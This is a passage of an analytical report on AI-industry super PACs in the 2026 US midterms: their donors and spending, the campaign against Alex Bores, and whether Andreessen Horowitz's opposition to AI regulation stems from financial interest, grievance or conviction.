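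Fairshake also helped friendly candidates in both parties, usually with advertisements about subjects other than crypto. Fortune (2024) noted that crypto's super PACs avoided mentioning crypto in the most important races. In the Texas primary of March 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", and that its closest reference to AI was a line about investing in technology to defeat China. Gober won the nomination.

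Publicly defeating opponents was the most expensive part of the model. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who distrusted crypto, $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman. All three lost. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, thinks these defeats probably made many other politicians hesitate to propose crypto regulation. If so, the spending had effects well beyond those three races, because a politician who fears a super PAC may change course before it spends anything.

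Fairshake may not have decided any of these races, though. Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year, which would have made reelection hard for any Democratic senator. Porter was running against Adam Schiff, who was better known and had far more money. Pro-Israel groups spent several times as much against Bowman as Fairshake did. A super PAC that picks opponents who are already in trouble can look more powerful than it is, and its threats work as long as politicians believe them. In July 2025, Trump signed the stablecoin law the industry wanted, and Leading the Future launched a month later.

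### Who paid for it?

Nearly all the money that super PACs in the network reported came from two venture capitalists and one couple at OpenAI.

| Donor | Amount | When | Professional investor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $25 million | August 2025 and February 2026 | Yes |
| Ben Horowitz | $25 million | August 2025 and February 2026 | Yes |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | September 2025 | No; he is president of OpenAI |
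| Ron Conway | $500,000, to Think Big | October 2025 | Yes |
| Joe Lonsdale's company | $250,000, to American Mission | Late 2025 | Yes |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | 2025 | No; it makes an AI search engine |

These gifts total about $75.9 million, and venture investors gave two thirds of that. Citation Needed reports a combined total of $80.8 million, but that counts $5 million twice, when the lead committee received it and again when the committee passed it to Think Big.

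The network's announcements give much larger totals:

| Date | Total the network announced | Outside money its super PACs had received |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $100 million | $25 million |
| End of 2025 | $125 million | about $51 million |
| April 2026 | more than $140 million | about $76 million |

The announced totals also cover nonprofits, whose income does not appear in election filings. That explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The network said it had $70 million in cash at the end of 2025, and NOTUS found that its three super PACs held almost $50 million of that. The other $20 million or so was presumably in the nonprofits.

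The rest of the gap appears to be money pledged but not yet paid. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz gave their second $25 million in February. If the network had already counted both second contributions as raised at the end of 2025, they account for $50 million of the $74 million gap, and the nonprofits' cash accounts for most of the remainder. This is only a reconstruction, which nobody outside the network can check without the nonprofits' accounts.

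The Brockmans did not make their second gift. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, summarises a New York Times report on a message that Brockman sent to OpenAI's staff in June. He wrote that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" and that the couple had no plans to give more. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had stated publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. Some of its employees saw Brockman's gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credits their pressure for his change of mind. In July, a group of employees promised more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC.

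After this the network depended even more on a16z. All of the $25 million the lead committee raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from venture capitalists, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The committee raised very little afterwards. Two thirds of Leading the Future's known money came from the founders of one venture capital firm, although reporters often call it the OpenAI super PAC.

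### Public First and Anthropic

Supporters of stronger rules founded a rival network, Public First, a few months after Leading the Future. Its leaders include Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Like Leading the Future, it has one PAC that supports Democrats (Jobs and Democracy PAC), one that supports Republicans (Defending Our Values PAC), and a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors (Public First Action).

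Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, on the condition that the group use the money only to educate the public about AI policy, not for elections. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy.

Anthropic's condition limits campaign spending less than it seems to, because a gift for public education frees a group's other money for campaigns if the group would have paid for that education anyway. Between April and June, Public First Action transferred nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). If the group respected Anthropic's condition, this money came from other donors, whom voters cannot identify. Carson has said that employees of several AI companies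 gave to the group. Some donors are public because they gave directly to a super PAC, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

Public First's announced total is also much larger than the amounts in its filings. It said in June that it had raised $80 million, but a list on Citation Needed from about the same time shows $15.4 million from the industry for its Democratic arm and $7.9 million for its Republican one. Nobody can therefore verify the large totals that both networks announce, and both have a reason to exaggerate, since politicians respond to the money they think a group has.

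The networks disagree less about policy than their advertisements suggest. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto says Leading the Future wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" and does not oppose every state law. Carson accepts that Congress may override state laws if it first passes a comprehensive law. They mainly disagree about how much safety regulation Congress should offer in exchange for overriding state laws.

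### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Leading the Future set out to publicly defeat Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered only developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It required them to write and follow a safety plan and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

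Governor Kathy Hochul signed the weaker version in December. It is closer to California's SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Leading the Future supports the final law, according to CNBC, but opposed Bores because he had pushed for the stronger version.

Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring and the Democratic primary would in effect decide the seat. In November 2025 the network promised to stop Bores and to oppose politicians across the country who played "political games" with America's lead in AI. Think Big eventually spent about $8 million against him.

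Supporters of AI regulation spent about twice as much to help him. Published figures vary:

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Whose support it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, June | $8 million | over $18 million | All groups for tougher AI rules; about $12 million from Public First |
| Rogelberg, June | $8 million | $19 million | All super PACs for AI safety |
| Sledge, October | $21.3 million for both sides together | about $13 million, by subtraction | Public First only |
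| Stan, November | over $8.1 million | about $15 million | Public First only |

The figures vary mostly because the writers count different groups' money. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* and Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, include groups outside Public First, while Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds up only the two main networks. The figures also depend on their dates, because committees file and correct reports for weeks after an election. That could explain why the June figure for Public First is the lowest, but not the $2 million difference between the October and November figures, which came months after the vote. The writers may have treated the nonprofit's spending differently.

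On 23 June Bores came second of five candidates, a few thousand votes behind Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won with 39%. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted to halt the construction of data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI camps that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

Leading the Future had kept one supporter of AI safety regulation out of Congress, but the voters had chosen another supporter. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, said it wasn't crazy to argue that the network should have backed Bores. The network's election-night statement mentioned support for "strong and smart guardrails" but not Bores. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way.

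Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown that supporters of AI safety could raise serious money. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed". Both were partly right. Public First spent more on Bores than on anyone else and he lost, but Leading the Future had shown other politicians that its opponents would pay to defend them.

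It is harder to say whether the $8 million caused the defeat. Lasher was the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. But the race was close enough that the attack advertisements, like many other factors, could have decided it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI rules, argues that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). But early polls often underrate little-known candidates, and Bores would have become better known during the campaign anyway. The attacks probably helped him most by bringing in donors who wanted to counter them.

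Kovacevich thinks super PACs like these are partly sending a signal to other politicians. After this primary, a state legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill knows it might bring $8 million against her and $19 million in her favour. That would hardly deter her if she could count on the help. But at the end of June, Public First's three super PACs had only about $2.1 million in the bank between them, while Leading the Future's main committee had $31.5 million. Public First Action could have sent more, but it might not have matched attacks on a second and third candidate.

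Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Democratic candidates in the whole cycle, practically all of it against Bores. It spent nothing against Scott Wiener, who had written both SB 1047 and SB 53 and was also running for Congress. Abundant Future, a super PAC with $4 million from Silicon Valley donors, supported Wiener. Leading the Future also spent nothing against Republicans, although some Republican legislators had proposed AI safety bills. One of them, Doug Fiefia of Utah, won his state Senate race in June after refusing to drop a transparency bill that the White House disliked.

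### The November results

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle. Of this, $50.2 million benefited Democrats and $28.8 million Republicans, by White's count on election day. The Democratic share is high partly because both sides spent heavily on the Bores primary, where an attack on Bores counts as help for other Democrats.

Leading the Future leaned towards Republicans. Later filings show that it spent $37.3 million on 50 races, including $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats. It could still fairly call itself bipartisan, and it had a practical reason to support both parties: a national AI law would need votes from both in the Senate.

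Both networks spent mainly on primaries. Sledge calculated that by late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general elections. White found that 72% of the money from crypto and AI super PACs went to competitive races. The figures differ because White's includes close primaries, such as the one Bores lost, and the $64 million crypto spent on Ohio's Senate race, while Sledge's leaves out crypto and counts primaries separately.

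The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge thinks this was because the AI industry had noticed how unpopular it had become. A CNN poll in September found that more than three quarters of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). The network may also have avoided the races that would decide control of Congress because it needed votes from both parties and wanted to protect its relations with Democrats, who were likely to win the House.

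The big exception was South Carolina, where the network supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won, the first Democrat elected to the Senate from the state since 1998. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million. Other totals range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, depending on the date and on whether they include Building the Future's advertisements.

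Graham's loss alone doesn't prove that the AI industry's support hurt him. Democrats won both houses of Congress that night, and Republicans lost in many states where no AI group had spent much. But voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, so the nickname probably didn't help Graham.

Laurie Buckhout, another candidate the network had supported, lost in North Carolina to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. The network had spent $509,000 for her in the Republican primary, and Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists several other Republicans backed by AI money who lost, including the Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. Their AI money came from a different group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future.

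Public First also had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost to Manny Rutinel, a supporter of AI regulation who had campaigned on the issue. In Alabama it spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques win a primary, but he lost in November even though legislators had redrawn the district to favour his party. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but that description left out its own losses.

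Leading the Future spent $37.3 million on candidates and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. About $18 million of its known income was left for everything else, such as running costs and gifts to allied groups. For instance, it gave $5 million to Build American AI and funded a committee supporting the Republican Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept's questions.

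### What can a win rate show?

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, two had not yet had theirs, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Both networks could claim a win rate above 90%, even though they opposed each other.

Crypto's record shows how backing favourites can produce a high win rate. After the November elections, a Fairshake spokesman told a newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to the losing side. Sherrod Brown, the senator whose defeat had made Fairshake's reputation,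 won back a seat in Ohio although crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him.

Suppose a super PAC has no effect on elections. It gives to 90 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning, and to 10 who each have a 50% chance. On average, about 88 of the favourites and 5 of the others will win, so the super PAC can report a 93% success rate. That rate measures how well it predicts elections. Measuring its influence would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without its money.

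Leading the Future could reasonably object to this in the case of primaries. A seat that is safe for one party in November may have a hard-fought primary in the spring, and a few hundred thousand dollars can matter there because voters know little about the candidates. Fox News reported that the network pledged $1.5 million for Republicans in three such districts, in Georgia, Iowa and Montana, who all faced challengers from their own party. Other primaries were not close. In Massachusetts, Think Big spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh, who was ahead by 15 to 20 points.

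The network's record is poor in the races where it spent most. It put more than a third of its direct spending into two races. Bores, whom it opposed, lost, but so did Graham, whom it backed. Counting Graham, Jackson and Buckhout, at least $7 million, or about a fifth of the total, went to candidates who lost. That share is much smaller than Fairshake's half, mainly because Leading the Future avoided close general elections.

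A lobby can also benefit from supporting a candidate who would have won anyway. The network spent $1.1 million on Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from the Bronx whose seat is safe in November. The spending might make him more willing to meet the network, or to defend a national AI law to other Democrats. In July the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, described its aim as "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard it did fairly well, since most of its candidates won their primaries and many were running in safe seats. It is too early to tell whether they will vote as the network hopes, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Torres already tended to side with the industry on AI, so even a favourable vote from him would be weak evidence that the money had influenced him.

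Piper, a critic of the network, declared it a failure the day before the Bores primary, arguing that Fairshake had succeeded because most voters don't care about crypto, whereas they are beginning to care intensely about AI. Chow (2026) likewise concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the super PACs favouring faster AI development had struggled to turn money into victories. Even Sam Altman, whose company's president had provided a third of Leading the Future's funding, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

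Piper is probably right that a sponsor does best when voters ignore its subject, but AI was not yet a leading issue for most people. A Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 voters found that it had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. Crypto PACs also did badly in 2026, although voters had no obvious new reason to care about crypto. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) described the results as upending what had seemed a reliable formula. If the formula failed for both industries in a good year for Democrats, it may never have been as reliable as it looked in 2024, when the largest target was a Democrat in a state that Trump won easily.

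Unlike Fairshake, Leading the Future also faced a well-funded opponent from its own industry. Nobody with tens of millions of dollars had wanted stricter crypto rules in 2024. The attack on Bores helped Public First raise money, and it made Brockman's donation so awkward at OpenAI that the network lost the second half of it. Andreessen and Horowitz had paid for most of a campaign to make politicians afraid of regulating AI, but by November there was little sign that it had worked.

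## Did financial stakes decide their view of AI rules?

Andreessen and Horowitz together gave Leading the Future $50 million. At the usual 20% share of profits, a16z's partners would earn that back if the campaign raised the value of the firm's companies by $250 million. a16z managed over $90 billion in January 2026, according to *The Power Brokers*, a profile by McCormick, a friend of the firm who used to advise its crypto arm. The required gain is less than 0.3% of that. The gift would make sense as a business expense even for someone with no opinion about AI safety, though people also give large sums to causes they believe in.

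### What a16z owned

In its August 2024 letter to Wiener, a16z said its investors had committed over $35 billion. Some of its best-known AI stakes were then little more than a year old. *Andreessen Horowitz*, a page on a site that tracks venture deals, shows that in March 2023 the firm led a $150 million round for Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and that it joined a $300 million round for OpenAI the next month. The site is unreliable on some other dates, but news reports from that spring match these two. Andreessen published his first essay against AI regulation in June 2023.

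a16z led a round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, in December 2023, and bought into Musk's xAI in May 2024. Failory, a site about startups, has since listed Mistral at a value of $14 billion.

The firm also kept raising money to invest in AI. In April 2024, while SB 1047 was before the state Senate, Horowitz announced $7.2 billion in new funds (*New Funds, New Era*, 2024). In January 2026 he announced more than twice as much.

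| Fund | April 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth (larger, older startups) | $3.75 billion | $6.75 billion |
| Infrastructure | $1.25 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Apps | $1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| American Dynamism (defence, manufacturing and similar industries) | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Everything else | $0.6 billion | $3.7 billion |

In August 2026, George and Raghuram (2026) announced in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* that the growth fund had reached $8.5 billion. Four of the six trends they gave as reasons to invest mention AI by name. Three days earlier, a16z had announced another $1.1 billion for the physical side of AI, including chips, data centres and robots (Stanciuc, 2026, *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*).

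Crypto had already returned cash to a16z's investors. According to McCormick, the firm's stake in Coinbase alone produced $7 billion for them before fees. The firm has raised nearly $10 billion across five crypto funds, according to The Information's *Andreessen Horowitz to Drop ‘Crypto’ From Name of Flagship Blockchain Fund*. Financial interest therefore explains the partners' 2024 complaints about crypto policy more easily than their complaints about AI policy. The SEC was suing Coinbase, whereas Biden's AI order imposed requirements on almost none of the startups in which they held stakes.

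Andreessen had a further stake through Meta, which pays its directors partly in shares. Meta had spent heavily on its open-weight Llama models. He joined its board in 2008 and was still a director when it lobbied against SB 1047.

### Is this "Little Tech"?

The label fits most of a16z's companies if each counts equally. The firm runs an accelerator, Speedrun, that invests up to $1 million in very young startups, and most of the companies it backs will never be large.

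It fits much less well when measured in money. McCormick lists a16z as an investor in 10 of the 15 most valuable private companies, including OpenAI, SpaceX, xAI, Stripe and the weapons maker Anduril. The data firm Databricks, which was worth $134 billion in January 2026, made up 23% of the value of everything a16z's funds held. a16z first bought into SpaceX in 2023, when it was already worth $137 billion, according to Garfinkle's *Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz, Valor, and the biggest VC winners* (2026).

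a16z argues that somebody has to speak for new companies in Washington. Established companies have their own lobbyists and a startup cannot afford one, so a venture firm, which profits when startups do well, should pay for the work. This is a good argument for a company with ten employees, but OpenAI and Databricks can hire lobbyists themselves.

The firm's size also ties its interests to larger companies. In the second half of McCormick's profile, Not Boring's *a16z*, Anne Martin, who invests Wesleyan University's endowment, calculates that a $1.6 billion AI fund with an 8% stake in a company would need that company to be worth $20 billion when it sells its stake to return the whole fund. Databricks was worth about 28 times its annual revenue. At the same ratio, a $20 billion company would have about $700 million in revenue, too much to count as small under California's SB 53, whose most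 extensive duties begin at $500 million.

SB 53 regulates only companies that train frontier models, and most of a16z's largest holdings do not. Stripe, for example, processes payments, and Revolut is a bank. Only a few a16z companies, such as OpenAI and xAI, clearly train such models.

### How a rule could reach a fund's returns

When a16z raised its first fund in 2009, it told investors that about 15 of the technology companies founded each year eventually accounted for roughly 97% of the stock market value of all those founded that year. So a rule that affects those few companies matters far more to a fund than one that affects all the others.

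A hypothetical $500 million fund puts $20 million into each of 25 startups. Each startup has a 4% chance of returning fifty times that investment, or $1 billion, and otherwise returns half of it, or $10 million. The partners take 20% of any profit. Suppose a new law makes AI developers liable for harm their models cause, which lowers each startup's chance of a fifty-fold return to 3%.

| Chance of a fifty-fold return | Fund's average proceeds | Chance that no startup achieves one | Partners' average share |
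|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.49 billion | 28% | $211 million |
| 4% | $1.24 billion | 36% | $166 million |
| 3% | $0.99 billion | 47% | $122 million |

Losing one percentage point costs the partners about a quarter of their expected earnings. It also gives the fund a nearly even chance of missing every big winner, in which case its investors lose half their money. If the law instead did not affect the winners but halved the proceeds from every other startup, average proceeds would fall only to $1.12 billion.

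A fifty-fold return is rare but possible. Founders Fund invested about $600 million in SpaceX over nearly twenty years. When SpaceX went public in June 2026, the stake was worth more than eighty times that amount, according to *Founders Fund's SpaceX stake is now worth over $50bn* (Dina, 2026).

The fall from 4% to 3% is the weak point of the example, because the law would have to stop one potential winner in four. If the fund owned 8% of its winner, that company would be worth $12.5 billion, and spending a few million dollars a year on auditors and lawyers would hardly hold it back. A law could stop such a company by blocking its main product, or by exposing it to damages so large that nobody would invest. SB 1047 might have done this to a startup that trained frontier models, but very few of a16z's nearly 100 AI companies trained them.

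### How rules could help the same fund

The top row of the table shows the effect of regulation that raises the chance of success from 4% to 5%. This could happen if the rules apply only to the largest developers, because their costs would rise, their releases would slow a little, and smaller rivals would have more time to catch up.

Startups that build products on other companies' models might gain too. If the law holds the developer responsible for a dangerous model, a startup using that model has less to worry about. The coding tool Cursor was one such startup when a16z invested in 2024 at a valuation of about $400 million, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. SpaceX later bought Cursor, and The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* reports that this sale and one other were together worth over $8 billion to a16z. a16z also owns part of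 Vals, which evaluates AI models and could win customers if governments made testing compulsory.

Regulation can also make people more willing to use a product. a16z accepted this argument for crypto when it lobbied for the 2025 stablecoin law. Banks and customers are more likely to hold a digital token if the law specifies which assets must back it. AI may be different, because hundreds of millions of people were using it before any such law existed. But a serious accident could frighten customers away from every AI company, including careful ones, so investors as a group could gain from a rule that prevents one.

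a16z's reply is that regulation strengthens the largest companies, because startups cannot afford the lawyers. But if a law exempts small companies, a16z gains through some of its holdings and loses through others, and an outsider who doesn't know the size of each stake cannot work out which effect is larger. The firm's interest in opposing all regulation of frontier models is therefore less obvious than it looks.

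### What technology founders believed in 2017

If a16z's financial interest didn't decide its partners' view of AI rules, they may simply have thought as many people in the industry did before those rules came up. The best evidence on this is a survey published in a political science journal in 2019. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) took the names of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. In February 2017 they wrote to 4,245 of them and got 691 replies, of which they used the 603 from American citizens and residents. Most of these respondents were millionaires.

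In the same week, they surveyed 1,152 donors to the two parties and 1,636 members of the public. They asked all three groups about social issues, globalization, redistribution and regulation.

The entrepreneurs were very liberal on most issues. Three quarters had supported Hillary Clinton and only 9% Trump. They favoured same-sex marriage (96%), higher taxes on incomes above $1 million (83%) and universal healthcare even if it raised taxes (82%). But on regulation they were more conservative than ordinary Republicans and close to Republican donors. For example, 82% wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted trade unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors.

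In one question, people chose among four combinations of policies. The table leaves out the least popular, which was to regulate tightly without taxing the wealthy.

| Group | Tax the wealthy for social programmes and regulate business tightly | Tax the wealthy but don't regulate tightly | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology entrepreneurs | 18% | 60% | 19% |
| Democratic donors | 63% | 35% | 2% |
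| Republican donors | 3% | 21% | 75% |
| Millionaires among the public | 32% | 30% | 29% |

Libertarians would want low taxes as well as light regulation, but only 24% of the entrepreneurs agreed with a statement of libertarian philosophy.

### How the survey separated interest from values

To test whether technology founders dislike regulation only because it costs them money, Broockman and his co-authors asked them about industries in which they had no stake.

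In one experiment, researchers asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among the entrepreneurs, 93% of those asked about Uber and 96% of those asked about florists thought the increases were fair. Most Democrats and most Republicans thought the florists' increases were unfair. The entrepreneurs' answers apparently reflected a general view of markets, not only support for a technology company.

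In another experiment, people rated their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 4, with the claim that government regulation does more harm than good. Some saw a version about business in general, and others saw one about technology, finance or pharmaceuticals. Agreement was higher for technology than for business in general, by 0.28 points among the entrepreneurs and 0.46 among Democratic donors. The researchers concluded that the entrepreneurs were not giving their own industry special treatment.

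The comparison with the donors suggests that self-interest did not drive the entrepreneurs' views, but the comparison with ordinary Democrats is less clear. The entrepreneurs' opposition to regulation was 0.78 points higher for technology than for finance, compared with a gap of 0.39 points among ordinary Democrats. So self-interest may have had some effect, even though the entrepreneurs also opposed regulation of other industries more than Democrats did.

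The researchers also surveyed Stanford students in 2018, before most of them had any business to protect. Among computer science students, 57% chose taxing the wealthy without tight regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. Computer science students' career plans may have shaped their answers, but those plans do not easily explain their support for higher taxes on the rich, since many of them could expect to become rich. They agreed with other Democrats on trade unions, which suggests that founders learn to dislike unions after they become employers.

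### Does this apply to investors and AI?

The survey sampled founders and chief executives, whose position differs from that of venture capitalists. A founder usually owns one company and may want protection from rivals, while an investor holds stakes in many and wants at least one to become enormous. Only 16% of those contacted replied, and the survey took place before anyone had proposed rules for frontier models. Someone who thinks the government should leave taxi fares alone might still want it to test a model that could help make a biological weapon, much as most supporters of free markets accept safety rules for nuclear reactors.

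Broockman and colleagues' survey makes it less likely that Andreessen and Horowitz invented their dislike of regulation to protect their AI stakes. Many people in their industry already disliked regulation in 2017, including people who would have paid more tax under the policies they supported. But Broockman and colleagues do not claim that values explain everything, and they say their evidence cannot show what causes what.

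The survey cannot explain why anyone changed party, because the same founders who disliked regulation had voted for Clinton. Malhotra (2023) returned to the question that November in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*. He thought the industry had previously worked within the Democratic Party to make it friendlier to business, but that hostility between the industry and the Biden administration was growing. He guessed that technology leaders had also moved right over Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech, but said he had no survey evidence for this.

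### Interest, grievance and conviction

There are three main explanations for why these investors opposed AI safety regulation: the rules threatened their investments (interest), they were angry at how Democrats, officials and others had treated them (grievance), or they believed such rules were harmful, whatever the effect on their own money (conviction). All three can be partly true of one person, but they lead to different expectations.

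| | When opposition should appear | Investors with similar holdings should | If money and principle conflict, they should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | After they own AI companies and a rule threatens them | Agree with each other | Follow the money |
| Grievance | After somebody injures or insults them; it should fade under a friendly president | Differ according to how they were treated | Accept losses to hurt their opponents |
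| Conviction | Before they have a stake, and under any president | Differ according to what they believed before investing | Keep to the principle and accept the loss |

Krugman's explanation combines financial interest with grievance, since he thinks technology leaders resented normal oversight and the loss of their special status. Andreessen blames elite universities, and told Douthat they were teaching students to be "America-hating communists". Krugman calls this crazy and cites a Brookings Institution study that found confidence in technology companies had collapsed among Americans of every age, race, education level and party. The study is good evidence that universities did not cause the public's distrust, but it doesn't refute Andreessen's narrower complaint about his companies' young employees.

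Andreessen mostly answers the charge of self-interest by accepting that he has an interest and arguing that it coincides with the public's. He and Horowitz say openly that venture firms and the country both profit when startups succeed. This is often true of competition, since customers gain when a new company challenges an old one, but the two interests can diverge on AI safety because investors would bear little of the damage from a disaster. Andreessen's partner Martin Casado was more modest. Brice quotes him as admitting, when he stepped back from the debate in December 2024, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias".

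### What timing can tell

The timing of Andreessen's first essay on AI rules is consistent with both financial interest and conviction, because his firm, a16z, bought stakes in OpenAI and Character.AI in the same few months that governments began discussing such rules.

In *It's Time to Build*, an essay he published in April 2020, before AI was at stake, Andreessen was already blaming regulatory capture for America's failure to build enough. This supports the view that he opposed AI rules out of conviction rather than financial interest, although he was then investing in other companies that regulators could hurt. Biden's AI order came after the 2023 essay, so only an older grievance, such as his anger over social media, could explain that essay.

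### Investors who owned the same companies

Musk and a16z both owned part of xAI in August 2024, yet Musk supported SB 1047 and a16z opposed it. Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for a decade, which suggests he supported the bill out of conviction. But he was also suing OpenAI, and a bill that slowed OpenAI down might have helped xAI catch up. Since his financial interest could explain support for the bill as easily as opposition, it explains very little unless one says in advance which holdings should lead to which view.

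The financial explanation works better for Vinod Khosla's disagreement with Andreessen over open-weight models, where each man's view matched his largest AI-related holdings. Khosla was one of OpenAI's earliest backers, and free models compete with OpenAI's. a16z also owned a share of OpenAI, but it owned part of Mistral, which gives models away, and far more of Databricks, whose customers benefit from cheap models they can run themselves.

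Anthropic's backers should be the best test, because the company has asked for regulation and is now worth as much as its rivals. It filed to go public in June 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026). If financial stakes decide investors' opinions, Anthropic's investors should want the rules the company wants.

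Some investors who worried about AI risk also had a financial stake in Anthropic, but they were worried before they invested. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had funded research on AI risk for years, led the company's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. They invested partly because of their concern about AI, so the concern explains the investment better than the other way around.

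Spark Capital and Menlo Ventures, ordinary venture firms that invested later, both owned shares in Anthropic by 2024, but neither campaigned for SB 1047, even after Anthropic judged it good on balance. Perhaps one holding among many was not enough to change their minds, or they saw no reason to anger other founders. By 2026 Sequoia and Founders Fund had invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. When the largest firms own shares in so many of the same companies, their holdings cannot explain much of their disagreement.

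### When money and principle conflict

a16z's support for open-weight models looks at first like a principle that costs it money, since it owns part of OpenAI. But Databricks and Mistral probably make the policy profitable for the firm overall, so its support for these models says little about its motives.

Andreessen's support for federal preemption is harder to explain by conviction. He admires Hayek, and an admirer of Hayek might let fifty states try different rules and see which work best. Andreessen instead wants one national rule, which is cheaper for companies that sell in every state. He could answer that free trade between states is also a principle, and an old one in American law. But his principles could support either position, and he chose the one that suited his investments.

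Financial interest does not easily explain Andreessen's attacks on universities, because their endowments supply some of a16z's money. Anne Martin first invested in the firm when she worked for Yale's endowment, and Wesleyan has since put money into 29 of its funds. An investor who cared only about raising the next fund would not accuse universities of teaching communism, or support a president who later raised taxes on the richest endowments. Andreessen seems to have let grievance or conviction outweigh a business reason for keeping quiet. He may have lost little by it, since a16z still raised $15 billion.

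The two founders differed in their political donations. According to Follow the Crypto, a site that tracks the crypto industry's political money, a16z and its partners gave $479,534 to the Senate Republicans' campaign committee and $188,600 to the Senate Democrats' for the 2026 elections, as one would expect from a firm that wants access to whoever wins. Horowitz gave to Democrats such as Ritchie Torres and Katherine Clark, the second-ranking Democrat in the House. The donations to candidates listed under Andreessen's own name went to Republicans. Financial interest explains Horowitz's giving well but Andreessen's less well, because a purely commercial donor would have given to both parties before an election that Democrats were likely to win.
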